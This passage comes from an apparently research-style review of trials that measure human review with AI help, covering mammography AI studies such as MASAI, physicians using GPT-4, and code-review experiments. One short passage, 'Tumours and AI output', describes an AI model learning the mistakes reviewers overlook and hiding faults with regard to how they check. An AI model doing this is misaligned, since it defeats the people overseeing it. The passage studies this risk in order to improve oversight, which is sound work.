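| Correct verdicts | 0 points | −9 to 9 | Not shown |
| False alarm rate | +12.5 points | 2 to 23 | Not shown; probably worse |

The company can show that the assistant doesn't lower recall by more than 5 points, provided it chose that margin in advance and the reviews are roughly independent. It can't show that the assistant raises recall. To have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant doesn't lower the rate of correct verdicts by more than 5 points, it would need about 1,350 reviews per arm, assuming the true rates are equal.

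The non-inferiority margin needs a practical justification. Unassisted engineers find half of the bugs, so a loss of 5 percentage points would mean missing one in ten of the bugs they now catch. Random grading mistakes also make non-inferiority easier to claim, because they shrink the measured difference between the two arms and can hide a real loss. A company that wants to show its assistant is harmless therefore has less incentive to grade well, and readers should check the quality of the grading before they accept the result.

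### What can be done with a small trial

Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the measure, the margin or the stopping point after seeing the results, or at least makes it visible when they do. Kwon, for example, recorded predictions before taking the measurements, and several turned out wrong. One rule depended on whether two versions came out "similar" but didn't define how close they had to be, so Kwon had to decide afterwards. A separate file of scoring rules was last changed about four minutes after scoring had begun. Kwon also changed the analysis after seeing the data, to allow for repeated runs on the same file, and published the old and new *p*-values side by side. Readers can judge these departures because they can compare them with the record. However, preregistration could not make up for a sample of only eight files.

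A Bayesian analysis combines the trial data with a range of effects considered plausible beforehand. Suppose the company believed before the trial that the assistant's effect on recall was probably between −20 and 20 points (a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10). After the trial, its best estimate would be a gain of 8 points instead of 12.5, with a 95% range from −3 to 20 and a 92% chance that the true gain is above zero. With a starting range half as wide, the best estimate would be 4 points and the chance of a gain 84%. These lower estimates reduce the exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin describe, but with so little data they depend heavily on the starting range.

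A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate that range partly from the data. If the company estimated the assistant's gain separately for eight kinds of bug, the model would pull each estimate toward the average, as Yu and colleagues did with their radiologists. A lucky result on one kind of bug would then be less likely to stand out, which would address much of the multiple-testing problem. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for clustered data partly because they are easy to extend to such cases. With only two or three groups, however, the data contain almost no information about how much groups vary, so the results again depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

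If grading is the bottleneck, an AI grader can stretch a small number of human grades. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which has the AI score everything and people score a random part of it. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average AI score on all reviews + average of (human score − AI score) on the reviews that people also scored

The last term removes the AI grader's average bias. If AI scores explain 40% of the variation in human scores, the point at which Arawjo considers the method worthwhile, then 100 human grades and a very large number of AI grades can give about the same precision as 167 human grades. Using the AI scores without the correction is dangerous because a larger sample makes a biased difference look more certain. The method doesn't help a company that is short of reviewers or bugs, since it reduces the work of grading the same 384 reviews without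 adding more of either.

Pooling several trials gives a more precise estimate. Four trials as large as the company's would together have a standard error of about 3.6 points if the assistant had the same effect everywhere. If its true effect varied among companies with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error would be 5.3 points, still smaller than that of one company's trial. But the pooled estimate will be too high if companies publish only their successes. If the true gain were 5 points and companies published only trials with a significant gain, the pooled estimate would be about 17 points, and adding more trials would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias. A public register of planned trials would let anyone pooling the results see which ones are missing.

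## Trials of decision aids in medicine

The company can learn from trials in breast screening, which were far larger than its own. Radiologists have used software to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. Researchers have tested this software on its own, in laboratories, in ordinary clinics and finally in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Early versions did well in the first tests but failed in practice.

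In breast screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for more tests, so doctors call the share of cancers that readers find "sensitivity". Specificity is the share of healthy women whom readers clear, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

### Good tests, poor results in practice

The first programs, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious areas of the image. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran one on mammograms taken before radiologists had found the women's cancers. It marked 89 of the 115 cancers that a panel thought had deserved a closer look. But the program also marked many harmless spots, and testing it without radiologists could not show whether they would act on the correct marks.

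*Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reports a study in which radiologists read 12,860 mammograms, each first without the software's marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers without the marks and 49 with them, while the share of women they called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. If the radiologists looked less carefully the first time because they knew the marks were coming, they would have found some of the eight extra cancers in an ordinary unassisted reading.

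In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied ordinary practice using records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

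*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with digital images and newer software, covering 271 radiologists and more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity barely differed. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.29 to 0.97).

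Neither study was randomised, so facilities that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't, or may have changed in other ways at the same time. But a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so much data. One likely explanation is that radiologists relied too much on the software and gave less attention to areas it left unmarked.

Cancer is also usually much rarer in a clinic than in a laboratory test. Suppose a program puts two false marks on every mammogram. If half of the mammograms in a laboratory test show cancer, readers see four false marks per cancer. In a clinic where 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, they see 500 false marks per cancer, and few people would keep treating each mark as a serious warning.

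### Radiologists in the laboratory

Modern AI systems are much better than those programs, and they have gone through the same stages. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists when tested alone. In a multi-reader multi-case study, the system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with little change in reading time.

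At a specificity of 77%, readers suspect cancer in almost a quarter of healthy women. The American radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study suspected it in under a tenth. Laboratory scans are often harder than average, and the readers also know that cancers are common in the test and that no patient will suffer from an unnecessary biopsy. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) compared the same nine radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic. The radiologists did better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

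This can make the software look better than it is. *ESR Essentials* summarises a systematic review in which AI had a larger area under the ROC curve than radiologists in laboratory studies of ordinary mammograms (0.87 against 0.81). When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two were about equal.

Results from clinics are more encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of screening practice, reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But the Danish figures compare different years, and the German radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. Ruling out differences between the women in the two groups requires randomisation.

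### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Women were assigned after their images had been taken, and neither they nor the staff taking the images knew which group a woman was in. Only 0.2% of the women invited to take part declined, so the trial population closely resembled the ordinary screening population.

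The AI changed both how many radiologists read each examination and what they saw while reading it. It first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. Radiologists saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 or more they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

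*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on the first 80,033 women. The researchers' main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers, and they could have halted the trial if detection in the AI arm had dropped to 3 per 1,000. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 5.1 in the control arm. That difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052), so at this point the trial showed that the new procedure was probably safe and greatly reduced the amount of reading.

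Two further reports gave the results for all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers what radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers doctors diagnosed later.

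| MASAI, full results | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was 29% higher with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings. Radiologists called back 83 more women in the AI arm and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms. In signal detection terms, the readers got better at telling cancer from harmless findings, rather than just becoming more willing to call women back.

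Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists also overruled the AI often, calling back only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk. If the radiologists had called back all of these women, false alarms would have been much more common.

The gain seems to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the first report's figures from the second's leaves about 94 cancers among the last 13,000 women in the AI arm and 59 among a similar number of controls. The AI arm's detection rate was therefore 57% higher in this later group, compared with 20% higher in the first report. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and to trust it. That is plausible, but a change of this size could also be due to chance.

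The arms of the MASAI trial differed in triage, risk scores, marks and instructions, so the trial can't show which of these helped. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, compares MASAI with two studies that used AI differently. In a Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection rose by 4%. In a Korean study, AI helped a single radiologist, and detection rose by 13.8%. The review gives a pooled figure but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

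### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found is a surrogate outcome, a quick measure used in place of what people care about, which here is fewer women dying or needing harsh treatment. This surrogate can mislead because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it means treating a woman for nothing. An aid would raise the detection rate even if all the extra cancers it found were harmless.

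Older software may have done something like this. As Lång and colleagues recount, Fenton and colleagues found 34% more *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, after facilities introduced computer-aided detection, but no matching increase in invasive cancers. The pattern is worrying, though the 34% increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, which counts cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Many of these cancers cause symptoms, and they tend to be aggressive. Finding a dangerous cancer early can prevent an interval cancer, but an aid that only adds harmless findings would not change the rate, because those cancers would not have become apparent anyway.

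The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 was just within the researchers' preset non-inferiority margin of 20%. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, since the interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's press release, calls the result a 12% reduction. The trial does make it unlikely that halving the reading caused many more dangerous cancers to be missed.

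It also doesn't show what the extra detected cancers were. The AI arm had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in that arm (420 against 355). Because of randomisation, both arms should have started with about the same number of cancers, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Most of the 65 were probably either harmless or cancers that a later screening would have found. Finding the latter earlier may be a benefit.

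Those 65 cancers also raise the reported sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower sensitivity in the AI arm from 80.5% to about 77%, not far above the control arm's 73.8%.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether AI mostly caught dangerous cancers early. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive *in situ* cancers (three in each arm), and radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the control arm. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were lowest-grade, and such cancers usually grow slowly. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because women in the AI arm should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly found dangerous ones early. None of the three reports measured deaths, as Sánchez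 (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from growths under 10 mm, and nobody measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

For the company with the code assistant, the counterpart of an interval cancer is a bug that a customer reports in a change an engineer approved. An assistant that mostly finds trivial bugs will raise recall without reducing these reports. The company could give the assistant to randomly chosen teams and count the reports over the next six months, though serious bugs may be so rare that it would need many teams.

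### When only flagged cases get the reference test

Biopsies are a good reference test, but doctors only do them on women called back after screening. If everyone misses a cancer, the woman therefore counts as cancer-free until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. This verification bias favours whoever decided which women to test.

In this invented example, 100 women have cancer. Radiologists found 70 of the cancers at screening. Another 15 were found within two years, and the last 15 after that. An AI later examined the same scans.

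| Cancers that count as real | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (70) | 100% | 60 of 70, or 86% |
| Also diagnosed within two years (85) | 82% | 68 of 85, or 80% |
| Also diagnosed later (100) | 70% | 76 of 100, or 76% |

Without follow-up, the AI seems clearly worse, and each cancer that it alone detected counts as a false alarm. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, found a similar pattern in real data. Compared with the radiologists, the AI detected fewer of the cancers they had found at screening but more of the interval cancers. Its relative accuracy improved when the researchers also counted cancers found in the next screening round and later.

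Randomisation doesn't remove the problem, because an aid that makes readers call back more women also leads to more biopsies. Interval cancers also help here, because MASAI could look for them among all the women, including those who weren't called back.

The company avoids verification bias in its trial by planting the bugs, but the bias would arise in everyday use, when engineers investigate the changes that reviewers object to and release the rest. To estimate roughly how many bugs reviewers miss, the company could ask senior engineers to examine a random tenth of the approved changes closely, then multiply the number of bugs they find by ten.

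### The same readers in both arms, and changing software

Sixteen radiologists read the scans in both arms of MASAI. Before each session they rolled a die, and a 1, 2 or 3 meant reading from the control arm. Differences in skill between radiologists therefore mostly cancelled out, but the design allows contamination, where help given in one arm affects readings in the other. Radiologists might have learned from the AI's marks what early cancers look like and become better at reading without it, which would make the AI look less useful. If their unaided skill declined instead, as the Polish colonoscopy study may have found, the AI would look more useful.

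Wang and Baiocchi point out that in trials of decision aids, unlike in drug trials, the person who gets the help is not the person whose outcome is measured. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women but only sixteen radiologists, all at one hospital unit. Its confidence intervals assume the women are independent, so they reflect how much the result might vary with other women, but not with other radiologists.

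In November 2026, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the start of EDITH, a trial with nearly 700,000 women. According to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, EDITH randomises by clinic day, so all women screened at a clinic on the same day are in the same arm. This is easier to organise than assigning each woman separately, but it doesn't by itself keep radiologists from working in more than one arm. The trial will compare the usual two readers with two uses of AI, replacing the second reader and triage. Its main outcomes are cancer detection and the share of women called back, and the University of Warwick plans to follow the women for a further four years to find cancers that appear later.

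By the time a trial has such follow-up, its software is usually out of date. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7 throughout. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a study of Norwegian scans, found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score did not improve (44.5% and 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, so the procedure would probably work at least as well, but nobody has tested that in a trial. Lång and colleagues stored the mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them. This will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

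Updating a decision aid mid-trial does less damage if both arms continue side by side, because the comparison stays fair, but the result is then an average over two versions of the aid. Experimenters should record the version used for every item so they can at least separate the results by version. This record matters even more with language models, because a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

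### Physicians with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested AI assistance on a much more open-ended task than reading mammograms, where the AI's output is a score and some marks. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT along with their usual resources, while the others had only their usual resources.

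For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the estimated difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92%. Its scores were an estimated 16 points higher than those of the unassisted physicians, though the interval ran from 2 to 30.

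As in Bean and colleagues' study of the public, the model could give good answers, but the people using it often didn't get them. One reason may be that the researchers had refined their own instructions to the model, while the physicians had no training and many had hardly used it before. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because most of the score came from listing evidence and only a small part from the final diagnosis. A physician with an hour for six cases may list less evidence than a language model. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. The trial was too small to exclude a useful improvement in diagnosis.

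Later trials suggest that the way people use the model matters. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. A customised GPT-4 and the clinician assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. Those using conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%. These results fit the idea that the physicians in the earlier trial had used the model badly, but the new trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show that the comparison caused the improvement.

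The effect of assistance also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, tested the same kind of chatbot on decisions about what to do next for a patient. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it, but took longer. Sánchez relies on Goh and colleagues' trial alone to conclude that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez's review also describes a trial in which physicians with training in AI were still misled by the model's wrong advice.

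All of these trials used written cases, so they are at the laboratory stage. In a clinic, a physician has to decide what to ask the patient and which details to give the model. The history of mammography suggests that a good result on prepared cases may not hold in a clinic, and that a poor one might improve with practice.

### What trial reports have to include

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items on AI to the general reporting standard for randomised trials. Researchers must give the software's version, explain how they selected its input and say how they handled missing or poor-quality input. They must also describe the skills users needed, what the software produced and how its output contributed to decisions. Finally, they must analyse the software's errors or explain why they didn't, and say whether others can access it.

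In the MASAI trial, the AI gave no score for 0.7% of examinations in its arm, mostly because of software failures. Those women had the usual reading, and the researchers still counted them in the AI arm. Counting them this way is right for a hospital that wants to know what will happen if it adopts the procedure, since its software will sometimes fail too.

DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to the stage before a large trial, when clinicians first use a system on real patients. Its 17 AI-specific items include who the users were, how they were trained, how often they followed the advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. It also covers ease of use and learning. Before anyone ran a trial on physicians' diagnoses, an early study of this kind could have revealed that physicians didn't know how to question GPT-4. Both standards concern reporting, so a trial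 with a misleading outcome can still satisfy them.

### Tumours and AI output

Like radiologists, people who review code or answers from an AI look for rare faults among many clean items, under time pressure and with an aid that is sometimes wrong. Medicine's evidence on false alarms, over-reliance and behaviour in laboratory studies is therefore likely to apply to AI review.

However, tumours don't adapt to the people looking for them, so MASAI's results become outdated only as the software and the radiologists change. An AI model trained on reviewers' approval, by contrast, can learn to make the kinds of mistakes they overlook, and a deceptive model could hide a fault in ways that take account of how they check. Recall measured on one model's output may therefore overstate recall on the next model's output, even if the reviewers and their assistant stay the same. Oversight protocols need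 retesting when the model under review changes, including on faults that someone has tried hard to hide.

An assistant that reviews AI output may be a copy of the model that produced it, and may miss a fault for the same reason that the model made it. This problem does not arise in mammography, where the aid is unrelated to the cause of the cancer.

Finally, in medicine, a biopsy or the patient's outcome usually provides a reference answer eventually. Some errors in AI output also come to light later. A billing error, for example, will eventually produce a complaint. But if a model gives a subtly wrong answer to a research question that no expert can settle, there may be no test or later outcome that reveals the error.

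## Trials of assistance in software review

Software researchers ran controlled experiments on review decades before AI assistants existed. These experiments are far smaller than the MASAI trial, but the researchers usually know where the faults are, so they can measure recall directly.

### Reading methods before AI

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared three ways of finding faults in small programs: reading the code to work out what each part does, testing the program against its specification, and running enough tests to execute every statement. Each of the 74 participants (32 professional programmers and 42 students) used all three methods, each on a different program. The four programs in the study contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made all the faults in two of the programs during development, and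 the other two also contained planted faults.

The professionals found the most faults by reading, and also found them fastest. One group of students did equally well with reading and specification-based testing, and another did about equally well with all three methods. A researcher who studied only that last group would probably have concluded that the method doesn't matter. Results also depended on the program and the kind of fault. Reading was best for faults in how parts of a program connect, while specification-based testing was best for faults in the order of steps. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found.

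Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared ways of finding faults in documents that describe what a planned system must do. They put 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Some reviewers searched however they liked, some had a general checklist, and some had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. Scenarios raised the share of faults found, and reviewers who used them were no worse at finding faults outside that class. The checklist made no difference. Team meetings didn't help either, because the new faults found in meetings were offset by faults that a member had found alone but the team never recorded.

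A scenario costs almost nothing, so it is a good baseline to compare an AI assistant against. If the company in the invented trial gave its unassisted engineers a procedure for checking loops and permissions, it might get some of the assistant's benefit without paying the fee.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, describe an experiment in which 106 people reviewed the same files in different orders. Reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. An assistant that moves risky files to the top might therefore help even if reviewers ignore its comments.

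### A ChatGPT review and a perfect one

Tufano and colleagues' own experiment is the published study most similar to the company's trial. They invited 82 developers, and 32 completed at least one review. The researchers analysed 72 of the 96 completed reviews, 24 per arm, so that each arm had the same programs. Those 72 reviews came from 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience.

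The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, into which the researchers had put 48 issues. Most were problems of structure or documentation that make code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The plan was for each developer to review three programs, one in each arm:

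- In the manual arm, developers started with nothing.
- In the ChatGPT arm, they started with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend.
- In the perfect-review arm, they started with a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers had written it and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, but they told developers that it was automatic.

| Average per review, unless stated | Manual | ChatGPT review | Perfect review |
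|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, whole arm | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, but the table's figures give 81% (7.1 of 8.8). Both can be right if the 89% averages each review's percentage, which gives short reviews as much weight as long ones.

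ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from them added few planted issues of their own. These developers reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for the additional issues ChatGPT had raised. The raters often disagreed, though rarely by two points.

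Developers who started from an automatic review also tended to comment on the lines it mentioned, while those who reviewed manually looked in more varied places. The researchers therefore recommend showing the automatic review only after people have finished their own. This should keep it from narrowing their attention, but it can't save them time.

### What the perfect review isolates

When an assisted arm does badly, the cause may be bad advice or the way people use it. The perfect review removes bad advice, since it had no false alarms and missed none of the planted issues. Any time developers spent therefore went on reading it, checking it and looking for other problems. They took about as long with it as with ChatGPT's review, and longer on average than with no help. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that a more accurate assistant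 automatically makes review faster.

However, the developers didn't know that the review was perfect. After months without finding a mistake in it, they would probably check it less, which would save time but risk over-reliance.

This arm also can't show whether developers were good at judging advice, because accepting everything was the right response. To find out, the researchers would have needed another arm with some convincing but false comments among the correct ones.

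The sample was too small to estimate ChatGPT's effect on recall precisely. Each arm had about 96 chances to find a planted issue (24 reviews with an average of four issues each), the same number as in the invented trial. The researchers' model estimates that ChatGPT's review changed the log odds of finding an issue by −0.004 (standard error 0.351). The 95% interval therefore runs from half to twice the manual arm's odds. If manual reviewers find an issue 50% of the time, people with ChatGPT's review might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. This result is consistent with a gain as large as the invented trial's 12.5 points. Clustering by developer probably makes the true uncertainty larger.

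The recall finding is also a poor guide to assistants in 2026. GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues, while Claude Opus 5's top five comments caught 71.9% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Reviewers who kept 90% of such comments would catch about 65% of those bugs before adding anything themselves.

Current AI models also miss bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small, deliberately contrived experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the intended behavior could be inferred from the code. One function used an interpolation method that was wrong only because of an unstated convention. In all five runs of one experiment, the AI raised a different concern about this function and declared the code correct. A human reviewer who knew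 the convention could catch this bug, unless the AI's approval discouraged them from looking.

### Newer experiments

Few newer trials compare bug-finding with and without an assistant. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code changes, lists reviewers' automation bias, fatigue and calibration as subjects for future controlled studies.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23% and the time per line of code by 40%. If both figures come from totals, the assisted reviews covered about 28% more lines each, so the two arms may not have been reviewing similar changes. Shorter reviews are an improvement only if engineers still find as many bugs.

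Other experiments have no unassisted arm. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two changes. For one, an AI gave them a summary and possible concerns before they started. For the other, it only answered questions, partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that automatic comments narrow people's attention. Developers generally preferred to get the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study measured preferences, so it can't be used to tell which version helped people find more bugs, or whether either was better than working alone.

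### Code labelled as AI-written

People who oversee AI usually know that an AI produced the work, and this knowledge may change how they check it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how they reviewed it.

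Participants looked at a labelled passage of six lines for about 5 seconds (33%) longer than an unlabelled one, and at a labelled passage of 25 lines for about 15 seconds (60%) longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages. Their eyes jumped about the same distance with and without the label. Since shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

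Besides naming the tool, the label highlighted the passage and included the instructions that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they had used those instructions, and some repeatedly looked back and forth between them and the code. The extra time may therefore come partly from comparing the code with the instructions, rather than from distrust of AI. A version with the same instructions attributed to a human author would separate the two explanations.

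The files also contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of them participants found. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful.

A label may make people look at code longer without changing their verdict. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code, two of them described as written with AI. The author's stated seniority biased their reviews, but the AI label did not. Experimenters can keep labels and stated seniority from distorting the comparison between arms by giving reviewers in both arms the same information about who wrote the code.

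### Comments resolved and bugs caught

Companies that already use review tools have much more data than any of these experiments. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a maker of home appliances. They analysed 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes) from three projects, 1,568 of them from after the bot arrived. Developers marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, meaning that they had carried out the suggestion. But pull requests took longer to close:

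| Average time to close a pull request | Before the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

Developers may have needed the extra time to fix real problems the bot found. The comparison is also between different months, some of them in the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The bot didn't replace human comments. These went from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request, a change that could be due to chance.

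The 73.8% resolution rate is hard to interpret because Beko required developers to label every comment before merging a change, and "resolved" may have been the easiest label to choose. Developers marked about 1,039 of the 1,408 comments examined as resolved, but the researchers counted only 88 code updates between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human had commented. If these counts cover the same pull requests, each update would have had to address six or seven resolved comments on average, although the bot left fewer than four comments on an average pull request. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "resolved" without making the change.

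Even an accurate resolution rate would be a weak measure of how many bugs an assistant catches. Suppose an assistant makes 100 comments about spelling and variable names, and developers act on 90 of them. Its resolution rate is 90% even if it missed every bug, because missed bugs produce no comments and so can't lower the rate. The rate also doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have raised the same points.

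Developers can also accept suggestions that make the code worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When developers adopted AI suggestions, the code's size and complexity grew significantly more than when they adopted human ones. Some of the added code may be useful, for example if it handles a missing case, but a resolution rate counts useful and useless additions equally.

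Resolution rates also vary widely. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. Differences in how each study counted resolved comments, as well as in the tools, probably explain much of the gap between those figures and Beko's.

Chowdhury and colleagues used another indirect measure, the share of pull requests that projects eventually merged. It was 45% when only AI tools had commented and 68% when only people had. The AI reviews didn't necessarily cause the lower rate, because a change that no person bothers to review may be one that nobody wants. The merge rate also doesn't measure review quality, since a reviewer could raise it by approving everything.

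Surveys have a similar problem with cause and effect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The tools may not help, or the most overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt them.

A company with a review bot could get better evidence by turning it on for a random half of pull requests, then comparing the two halves on closing times and bugs found later.

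### Perceived and measured time

Many companies simply ask developers whether a tool helps. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, had nine developers use a review tool for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. At Beko, ten of the 22 developers surveyed thought the review bot had sped up development and three thought it had slowed development down, although pull requests were taking longer to close.

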